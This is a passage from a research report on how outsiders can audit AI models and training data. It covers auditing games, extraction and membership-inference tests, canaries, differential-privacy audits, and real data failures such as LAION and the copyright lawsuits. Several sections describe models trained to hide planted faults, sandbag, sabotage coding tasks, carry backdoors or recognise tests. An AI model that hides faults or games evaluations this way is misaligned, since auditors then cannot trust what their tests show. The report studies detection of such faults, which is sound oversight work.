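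Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors give the model the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, and limit their claims to what the comparison supports. Some tests have no realistic counterpart, and the protocol does not stop a model from adapting to it. In such cases an assessor may have to withhold a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

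### The case for more access and its costs

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for prompts like those tested. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, testers can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and use fine-tuning to reveal dormant abilities. Access to the training data lets them investigate poisoning and trace a fault to its source.

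The later experiments support part of this argument. Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the sandbagging game, and searching the training data was important in the hidden-objective game. They give weaker support for reading activations. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. The best black-box tools did better overall. An outside assessor who had to choose might therefore ask for the fine-tuning data and permission to fine-tune before asking for interpretability tools.

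Giving auditors more access increases the risk that someone leaks the model or the developer's trade secrets, and people could misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools through an interface that does not release the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, with legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. They acknowledge that on-site work is expensive and that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

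Even with these safeguards, auditors may find evidence of weak performance or careless risk management, which can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict access for this reason unless the law requires them to grant it, although deeper audits would also help developers fix faults and earn trust.

### Planted and natural faults

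The catch rate in these games may be higher or lower than the rate for natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model in a way that interpretability tools can often read, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. Testers in a game also have good reason to expect a fault, whereas an assessor at Larkfield might stop looking after a few days without finding one. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

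Other features make planted faults harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench training also taught models to conceal their bad habits, which web text that happens to teach a bad habit does not do. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag need not reason about it in writing, so testers cannot catch them by reading their reasoning, though this might work on a model that developed the behavior by accident.

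Catch rates on the hardest AuditBench models therefore probably understate how often tests would find accidental faults. They may overstate how often tests would find deliberate ones, because a real attacker can choose a fault that the game's designers did not consider. AuditBench and the games with saboteurs and sandbaggers planted their faults by fine-tuning, so their catch rates may not apply to faults from pretraining.

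In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* used activations to separate, almost perfectly, the prompts that would set off a planted backdoor from those that would not. Anthropic left open whether this would work on natural examples of deception. The prompts it detected also already contained the trigger. Such a detector could be valuable for monitoring a model in use, but it has nothing to detect in testing unless the tester happens to supply the trigger.

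### Which faults tests find and which they miss

Tests are most reliable for behavior that appears often in ordinary use. In AuditBench, conversation alone was enough to identify flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. In 60 of 64 runs, it also exposed models that withheld information from users who might harm animals. Overt sabotage was also detectable, as long as a person read the most suspicious transcripts.

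Results are less predictable when the behavior depends on the subject or the user. Some AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and ordinary conversation rarely revealed this. When a tool made two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This was a clue about the training data that the agents had not thought to ask about. They followed it up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

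Subtle underperformance is even harder to detect, because each poor answer can look like an ordinary error. Treutlein and colleagues write that auditors might have to compare average performance across many tasks, and that their automated agents had not done this effectively.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger found that query-only audits largely missed narrow faults that depend on a trigger. Checks of the training data did flag poisoned examples, but with less precision as those examples made up a smaller share of the data. An assessor worried about such a fault at Larkfield would probably learn more from the fine-tuning data, and from records of who could add to it, than from sending the model more prompts.

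## Leakage and consent: what can be read from a model's outputs

A tester who has the text in question can check for leakage directly, because leakage involves no hidden trigger. One method, extraction, is to try to make the model reproduce the text. Another, membership inference, uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text to estimate whether it was in the training data. Testers can also plant marked items, called canaries, before training and look for them afterward.

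### Extraction

To test for extraction, the tester gives the model the first part of a passage and checks whether it continues with the rest. Older tests check only the most likely continuation and record a yes or a no. But models in ordinary use choose their words partly at random, so newer tests calculate the probability p that the model would produce the exact continuation. This is the product of each token's probability given everything before it, and it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each token in a 50-token continuation a 90% probability would produce that continuation only about 0.5% of the time.

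In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this score to 200 books and 14 models. They used 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test through the whole book. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts. To check that this threshold excluded lucky guesses, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. In one 2025 novel, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

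The table gives the share of two books that they could extract at three stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
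| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both books. At the 0.1% threshold, the researchers could extract about 96% of the *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B. When they gave the model the first few words of the first chapter, it generated a near-exact copy of the entire book, though they had to supply the chapter headings because it tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

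The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so a developer could truthfully report a low average extraction rate for a model that contains a whole novel.

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, the text was almost certainly in its training data, but the tester cannot tell which copy the model learned from. Microsoft's Phi-4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it reproduced Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama that one of the tested books quotes. Both are widely available on the web.

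A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text was absent. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table, and none of them reproduced more than 0.4% of it. The result also depends on the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 50 tokens to 800, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

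Counting only exact matches misses near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counted continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no chance of exact reproduction had more than an 85% chance of being reproduced nearly word for word.

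*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that commercial models can also reproduce long near-verbatim passages from books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning led models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to recall books verbatim. A model that passes an extraction test on release may therefore fail the same test after a customer fine-tunes it.

### Membership inference and the problem of dates

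A model usually assigns somewhat higher probabilities to text it has trained on. The simplest membership test takes the average log-probability per token as its score and classifies a text as a member, meaning part of the training data, if the score is above a threshold. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. A standard legal notice will score high even if the model never saw that particular copy. Stronger tests therefore use a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way but without the text:

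score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

Here L is the average log-probability per token that each model gives to document d. Researchers often measure a test's performance by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

To find out how well a test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Developers of large models rarely publish their data, so researchers often sorted texts by date. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members.

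Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple program to sort these texts by their words, without querying any language model. At a 5% false alarm rate, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published membership test identified 43.2%. Looking only for dates in the text identified 52.3%. The researchers found similar faults in all eight test sets they examined.

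Choosing closer dates did not completely solve the problem. With research papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members, word choice alone still separated the two groups slightly better than the best membership test did. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4", a model released that month. Nobody can tell from results on such test sets whether a membership test detected training or only the difference between the two groups.

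Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, propose a correction for auditors who can neither retrain a model nor choose what goes into its data. The auditor first trains a separate classifier to estimate π, the probability that a text is a member judging by its features alone. By Bayes' rule,

odds of membership = π/(1 − π) × likelihood ratio of the model's response

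If a text's date and topic put π at 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 before anyone queries the model, so a correct guess about that text is poor evidence of leakage. One version of the method therefore keeps only one in nine correct guesses about such texts, chosen at random, but keeps every correct guess about texts for which π is 50%.

They tested the method on a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using machine-written text as non-members. They measured leakage by μ, which is 0 for a model that leaks nothing. At the last of three checkpoints, an uncorrected audit would have put μ at 1.86 or more. The corrected lower bounds were between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the classifier.

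The correction fails if the groups have too little in common. Cebere and colleagues tried it with emails from the energy company Enron as members and a collection of spam as non-members. Classifiers could tell the two apart almost perfectly without the model, and the corrected lower bound fell to 0. The model may still have leaked data, but the audit could not establish that it had. The auditor also needs some texts known to have been in the training data, so an outsider may still depend on the developer's records or disclosures.

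### How strong membership tests are

Membership tests perform modestly once researchers remove these differences. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion weights, to run one of the strongest known tests. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. They also found no correlation between how well the test worked on a text and how easily they could extract that text, so one kind of test cannot substitute for the other.

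*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion weights, using members and non-members matched in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed some results by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent. *CheckMIABench* (2026), which compared texts a model had already seen in training with texts it had not yet reached, also found that current tests had limited success.

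Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents alike in source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the data. The original model had seen the same data apart from these substitutions, so it served as an almost ideal reference.

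In 4,832 of the pairs, the documents were new to the model and it was trained on the added one only once. That single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, and the added document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the added ones. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so it barely changes the odds. Tests without a reference model, which are often all an outsider can run, had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

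Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. The test detected 41% of research papers that the model had trained on four times and 79% of those it had trained on eight times, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. It also detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that the model had trained on once, when the researchers compared them only with other posts from the site. Fine-tuning data may also be easier to detect. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a detection rate of 12.4% at a 1% false alarm rate for one dataset used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B.

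Evidence also accumulates across documents, which helps show whether a developer used a whole collection. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% false alarm rate. When they used a publicly released earlier version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs.

The collections being compared must be well matched, because a larger collection does not cancel out a difference in topic. When the test compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 research papers the model had never seen, it wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on many other papers, which made unseen papers more predictable too.

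A positive result on a well-matched collection can be strong evidence of use, but on one document it is a reason to investigate further. An assessor with access to Larkfield's dataset would do better to search it directly, since a search finds exact copies without this uncertainty.

### Canaries

With a canary, the tester can choose at random which text to make available for training. Suppose an author invents 1,000 sentences of the same form, each with a made-up name and a random ten-digit number, and publishes one of them chosen at random. After the model is released, the author compares the probabilities it assigns to all 1,000 sentences. If the published sentence never entered the training data, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Date and topic cannot explain a high rank, because the author chose the sentence at random.

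A positive result is good evidence that the developer trained on the page or a copy of it. A negative result may mean that the developer left the page out, that a filter removed the odd-looking sentence, or that the sentence appeared too rarely for the model to memorize it.

Ordinary canaries work poorly when training affects a model's style more than its memory of particular words. This matters for private documents that customers upload to a chatbot. Major providers say they do not train on such documents by default, particularly for business customers, but *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) points out that outsiders have no technical way to check. The paper introduces a test for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which ratings of a model's answers shape its later behavior.

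The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them, with an instruction that links the marker to an unusual style, such as a certain sequence of emoji. The auditor then gives better ratings to answers in that style. If the provider trains on the documents along with the ratings, the model may learn to associate the marker with the style. To check, the auditor takes new documents, with and without the marker, and calculates

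s = average of [log p(m | document with marker) − log p(m | document without marker)]

where m is the emoji sequence or other pattern. A positive s means that the marker makes the pattern more likely.

For each of two tasks, the researchers trained 50 models that used the documents and 50 that used only the questions, answers and ratings. On question answering, the test detected 67% of the models that had used the documents, at a 10% false alarm rate. This estimate is rough because there were so few models (90% confidence interval: 33% to 77%). On meeting summaries, the test detected 60%. An ordinary canary made of random text had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing.

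The likelihood ratio of a flag in the question-answering experiment is 6.7. If one provider in ten broke its promise, a flagged provider would have a 43% chance of having broken it, and a provider that passed would still have a 4% chance. A flag would justify asking for the provider's training records, but not accusing the provider publicly.

The test would also be harder to run on a real service. The auditor's conversations made up 1% of the training data, which might mean hundreds or thousands of conversations, and the signal collapsed when the share fell below 0.1%. The experiments used two small models and did not test how many of the conversations a provider's filtering would remove. The auditor also needs token probabilities, which some providers do not reveal.

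### Differential privacy: a procedure with a theorem about behavior

A developer can also limit leakage in advance by training with differential privacy. In the usual method, the training program caps how much each example can change the model's weights and then adds random noise to hide what remains. Let D be a dataset that includes a certain document and D′ the same dataset without it. As Cebere and colleagues state the definition, a training procedure A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes E,

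P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The developer chooses ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. If E is the set of models for which a membership test flags the document, the left side is the test's catch rate and the probability on the right is its false alarm rate. When δ is negligible, the catch rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false alarm rate.

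| ε | e^ε | Highest possible catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.23 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit |

At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 2,981% on the catch rate, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better. An assessor therefore learns very little from hearing that a model is "differentially private" unless the developer also gives the value of ε.

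For a small ε, the theorem is much stronger than a clean test result because it limits the likelihood ratio of a flag to e^ε for every possible membership test, including ones not yet invented. But the guarantee covers one example at a time. If the same private letter appears in five training examples, the limit becomes e^(5ε), which is about 148 at ε = 1, and the bound at a 1% false alarm rate again rules nothing out. Cebere and colleagues also note that few large training runs use differential privacy, because it reduces a model's performance and developers would have to rebuild their data systems.

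The theorem applies only if the code carries out the procedure correctly. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested the official code for Backpropagation Clipping, which its developers had claimed achieved an ε of 0.21. Tramèr's team used the code to train 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on a version that differed in one image. They then tried to tell from a finished model which set it had been trained on, and succeeded too often for the claimed ε to be true. They calculated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

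*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) explains how a small coding error can break such a guarantee. A correct program caps each example's influence at some value C and then divides the total by the number of examples in the batch, B. One example can change the result by at most C/B, and the program adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. If the program divides by B before applying the cap, one example can change the result by as much as C. In a batch of 500, that is 500 times the change the noise was designed to hide. A reviewer who checked only that the code caps each example and adds noise would find both steps and miss the error.

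Researchers have also planted errors like this to see whether audits find them. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), every audit method detected a cap applied at the wrong point, and the most sensitive one showed that ε was above 35. Noise that was slightly too weak was harder to detect. The most sensitive method detected that a claimed ε of 1.27 was really 1.57, but more conventional methods missed the error even when the true value was 2.17.

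These audits are behavioral evidence about a process. They can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one, since a better test might reveal more leakage. To rely on a claimed ε, an assessor needs the mathematical proof, a review of the code, and an audit that failed to refute the claim.

### Why consent needs records

Suppose that Larkfield and a competitor train on the same million essays, in the same order and with the same settings and random numbers, but the writers gave permission only to Larkfield. In principle the two models will be identical, so any test of their behavior will have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Inspecting the datasets would not help either, because they contain the same essays. To establish whether a writer gave permission, an assessor needs licenses, consent forms, correspondence or the testimony of the people involved.

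Permission often comes with conditions. A writer may allow research but not commercial use, or may withdraw consent before training begins. The assessor therefore has to match each document with a permission that covered how and when it was used. Larkfield's signed licenses would be of little help if nobody could tell which documents they covered.

The records can also be wrong. Someone who did not own the rights may have signed a license, and a developer that knowingly took material without permission has a reason not to log it. Asking the writers for their copies of the agreements independently checks Larkfield's licenses, but not material missing from its records.

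Tests can reveal such omissions by contradicting a denial of use. If a novel is missing from Larkfield's records but Larkfield's model reproduces whole chapters of it, then either the records are incomplete or the text arrived inside another source. Larkfield might reply that it copied the chapters from a fan website. That could answer an accusation that it downloaded a particular pirated file, but it would not mean that the author had given permission. A similar test could expose a false statement in a public summary of training data. Plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits often cite extraction research.

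A clean test gives much less support to a denial. Good privacy protection makes unauthorized use harder to discover. If a developer trained on stolen letters with differential privacy at ε = 1, no membership test could have a likelihood ratio above about 2.7 for a letter that appeared once. The model would reveal very little about any letter, which would protect the writers' privacy, but they would probably need the developer's records or a whistleblower to find out that the developer had used their letters.

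## Known training data failures and what exposed them

Six cases have enough public documentation to compare the safeguard or defense the developer offered with the evidence that exposed the fault. Two involve publicly downloadable image datasets, three involve copyright, and one involves propaganda that may have reached chatbots through training data or live web search.

### LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. Developers download the images from the links to train on them. Stability AI used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

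LAION had publicly described its filtering procedure before the press reported illegal images in the dataset in December 2023. LAION (2023) replied that it had developed "rigorous filters" and pointed to its announcement of an earlier, smaller dataset. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021), that announcement, describes the steps. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, compared each image with a list of categories, some of them sexual. If either of the two closest categories was sexual, the image got a warning tag. The filter then dropped tagged images whose captions contained words related to children, as well as images that CLIP matched to such words.

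The announcement also reported a small test in which the team labeled 3,456 entries by hand and found 12 explicit images, of which the tag had caught 4. That is a catch rate of 33%, although with only 12 images the true rate could be between about 10% and 65%. Schuhmann considered this "not an issue" because explicit images made up less than 1% of the total. That may have been reasonable for adult content, but the catch rate was a warning about illegal images, since one of the removal steps checked only images that already had a tag.

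David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that the discovery began with a tip from an outsider who had reported suspicious content but could not get anyone to act on it. Thiel's team submitted a sample of links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The sample produced no matches, but the team found some when it selected images with suspicious captions or high scores for explicit content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches. The team then searched for images similar to the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan.

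*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million links. A random sample of a million links would have had a 16% chance of including at least one of the 1,008, so the search depended on knowing where to look and having a list to match against.

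The explicit-content detector had worked on most of these images, scoring them above 90%. Thiel had started with high-scoring images, which would exaggerate this pattern, but LAION found the same pattern when it later matched the whole dataset. The filtering was weak at recognizing that the images showed children. Thiel told Hendrix that the filter relied on words such as "underaged", which people who post such images avoid and which describe a legal concept that an image model does not really learn. LAION could have removed every known image by consulting a child safety organization while assembling the dataset.

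A test of Stable Diffusion could not have shown whether the dataset contained illegal images. According to the study, an image model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult sexual content. It could therefore produce illegal images without having trained on any.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes how it matched the links against 16.2 million fingerprints and web addresses from child protection organizations, and against further fingerprints from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, along with tens of millions of harmless entries so that nobody could find the illegal material by comparing the two versions.

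The 2,236 figure is an upper bound only for images the organizations already knew about, though LAION says this upper bound refutes claims of many thousands. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which fail if anyone has cropped or resized the image. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study had found. LAION concedes the main point, that current filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that others use such fingerprint lists too.

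LAION's leaders already knew in 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets, according to chat messages that 404 Media examined. *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Google trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release Imagen after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, Fortune (2023) reported.

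### CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, is a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. They filtered out explicit material and ran a face detector so that the standard download program would blur the faces the detector found. In their tests, the detector caught 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for a commercial alternative.

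Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, inspected a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. They used text recognition and keyword searches to find likely documents and checked them by eye, because the automatic tools produced many false positives. They found credit cards with security codes, driver's licenses, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates, none of which face blurring hides.

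The search for résumés produced 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible and apparently genuine documents. The researchers could match 168 of these to a real person's online profile. Scaling up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

To test the blurring, they ran the commercial detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none, and people confirmed a human face in 854 of them. At that rate, the full dataset contains about 109 million images with unblurred faces (95% confidence interval: 100 million to 119 million), and the real number is higher because the commercial detector also misses faces. Most of the confirmed faces were small and low quality, so the number of recognizable people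 is lower than the total suggests.

An assessor could have predicted misses on this scale from the curators' documents, using the detector's catch rate and the number of images with faces, but finding the passports required inspecting the data.

Hong and colleagues did not test any model, and they point out that personal data in a training set will not necessarily leak. They also could not determine which commercial models had trained on CommonPool. By the time they wrote, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, 2.2 million times. The curators intended the data for research, but the license allowed commercial use.

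### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, found by questioning ChatGPT that the chatbot could reproduce its members' lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It did this without needing access to a dataset, using prompts as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German pop hit. GEMA sued OpenAI over nine songs.

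OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. In November 2025 the court ruled that the models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. It reached this conclusion from the outputs, without knowing the specific training data. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It also rejected the argument that users were responsible for the outputs, because the prompts were too simple to have provoked them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose how extensively it had used them.

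Klos (2025) reports that nobody at the trial disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The argument was about whether the models had memorized them, so the outputs were needed only as evidence of memorization. OpenAI appealed in December, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026.

The same court then ruled for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, says Suno denied copying songs directly but admitted during the case that it had used "Forever Young" and other songs while developing its model. The court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also found that the model had memorized them. Outputs can support the finding about memorization but could not have revealed how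 Suno got past YouTube's restrictions. This judgment is not final either.

### Downloaded books in California

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of Claude for training on pirated books. Anthropic claimed fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 the judge accepted that defense for training on books Anthropic had bought, but not for the millions it had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* explains.

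The authors' case was about which files Anthropic had downloaded and from where; they did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. No test of Claude could have decided the case, because a model learns the same words from a bought copy as from a pirated one. The authors' lawyers could demand information about the downloads only because there was a lawsuit. The judge allowed a class action over the piracy alone. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* describes the class as the owners of rights in nearly 500,000 books from the two libraries, so what Anthropic had downloaded also determined who could be paid.

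Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and agreed to destroy the downloaded files. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports that the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. Because Anthropic settled before trial, no jury ruled on the piracy claims.

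### Planted propaganda

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their test answers. Some commentators took this as evidence that the network was deliberately poisoning training data, a practice they called "LLM grooming".

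Alyukov and colleagues challenged that explanation later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their small test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of these references appeared in answers to questions that few reliable sources covered, which suggests that the chatbots' live search had found nothing better. NewsGuard had asked about false claims the network was known to spread, which may explain part of the difference in results.

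Both sets of tests are good evidence of what a user might read, but they cannot establish that the articles changed the models. A tester could learn more by switching search off and asking again. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, though not necessarily from this network. A claim that first appeared after the model's training ended can only have come from search or the user.

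### Which evidence exposed the faults

| Case | Safeguard or defense | Fault | Who exposed it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Filters for illegal images | 1,008 validated links to child abuse images | Stanford researchers, after a tip | Data inspection |
| CommonPool | Face blurring, filters for explicit content | Identity documents, over 100 million images with unblurred faces | Academic researchers | Data inspection |
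| GEMA v. OpenAI | Denial that the model stores lyrics | Nine memorized lyrics | GEMA | Model test |
| GEMA v. Suno | Denial of direct copying | Songs taken from YouTube without a license | GEMA | Litigation, including an admission |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use | Millions of pirated books | Authors and their lawyers | Litigation over downloads |
| Pravda network | None specific to the network | False claims in answers, cause disputed | NewsGuard | Model test |

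Data inspection, model tests and litigation each exposed two of the six failures. Process audits and insiders exposed none, and the tip about LAION came from outside the organization. The categories overlap, since GEMA also needed a court to enforce its findings and Suno's outputs were part of the evidence against it.

Process evidence still mattered. The decisive facts in *Bartz* concerned how Anthropic had acquired its books, but they came out because opponents forced the company to disclose them. The public summaries that the AI Act requires have revealed much less. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources then involved in lawsuits over AI training.

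Six cases are too few to rank the methods, and they are not a random sample. Both inspected datasets were open, and Thiel told Hendrix that the LAION study was possible only because of that openness. The Stanford team scanned only LAION for that study, so other datasets may contain similar images (Fortune, 2023). Copyright owners have a financial reason to look for their own work, while someone whose passport is in a dataset may never find out. Process audits may have exposed nothing partly because few have taken place and their results are usually confidential.

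None of the six is a confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because testers often miss narrow faults even when they know one may be there.

### What a failure register would have to record

No public register links training data failures to earlier assessments of the same data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, reproduces the 404 Media article in its entry on LAION. The entry covers how Stanford found the images, but not how many other datasets had similar filters and no known failure.

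A list of failures can support opposite conclusions if we don't know how many developers are certified. Suppose a register lists 30 failures, 20 of them at certified developers. If 800 of 1,000 developers are certified, 2.5% of the certified ones and 5% of the others have failed, so the certificate looks useful. If only 400 are certified, the rates are 5% and 1.7%, so the certificate looks counterproductive.

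A useful register would therefore have to list every dataset and model at release, by exact version, with the results of all assessments to date. It would have to record them before anyone knew which entries would fail, and include measured catch rates as well as passes and certificates. Someone independent of the assessors would have to decide what counts as a failure, using definitions fixed in advance. For example, CommonPool's curators had disclosed that it probably contained sensitive data, so it is debatable whether the passports were a failure of their assessment or a risk they had correctly described.

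Counting failures is harder when models share data. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on one version of Stable Diffusion. If each counted as a separate failure, a single bad dataset could dominate the statistics, so the register would have to record which datasets and models each new model came from.

The register would also need to record searches, including those that found nothing. Stanford's first sample of LAION produced no matches, and a register based on that sample alone would have listed the dataset as clean. If researchers search open datasets for months and closed ones not at all, openness will appear to cause failure. Inspecting a random selection of datasets with the same methods would correct for this. Closed datasets could stay private. LAION matched its whole dataset against the lists without opening any suspect images, and a commercial developer could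 do the same on its own computers. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the developer had checked all of its data.

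## Food safety: audits, product testing and outbreaks

Food safety has independent records of failures, which AI lacks. Health departments trace outbreaks to particular kitchens and factories regardless of how auditors rated them, so researchers can compare earlier ratings with later outbreaks. The field also produced a well-known argument for controlling a process instead of relying on tests of the finished product.

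### From astronaut food to HACCP

In the early 1960s, NASA and the food company Pillsbury had to make food that would not sicken astronauts in flight. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the team at first concentrated on testing finished food for the Gemini flights, and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. Laboratory testing also uses up the food it examines, so to guarantee every portion this way, the team would have had to test all of it, leaving nothing for the crew to eat.

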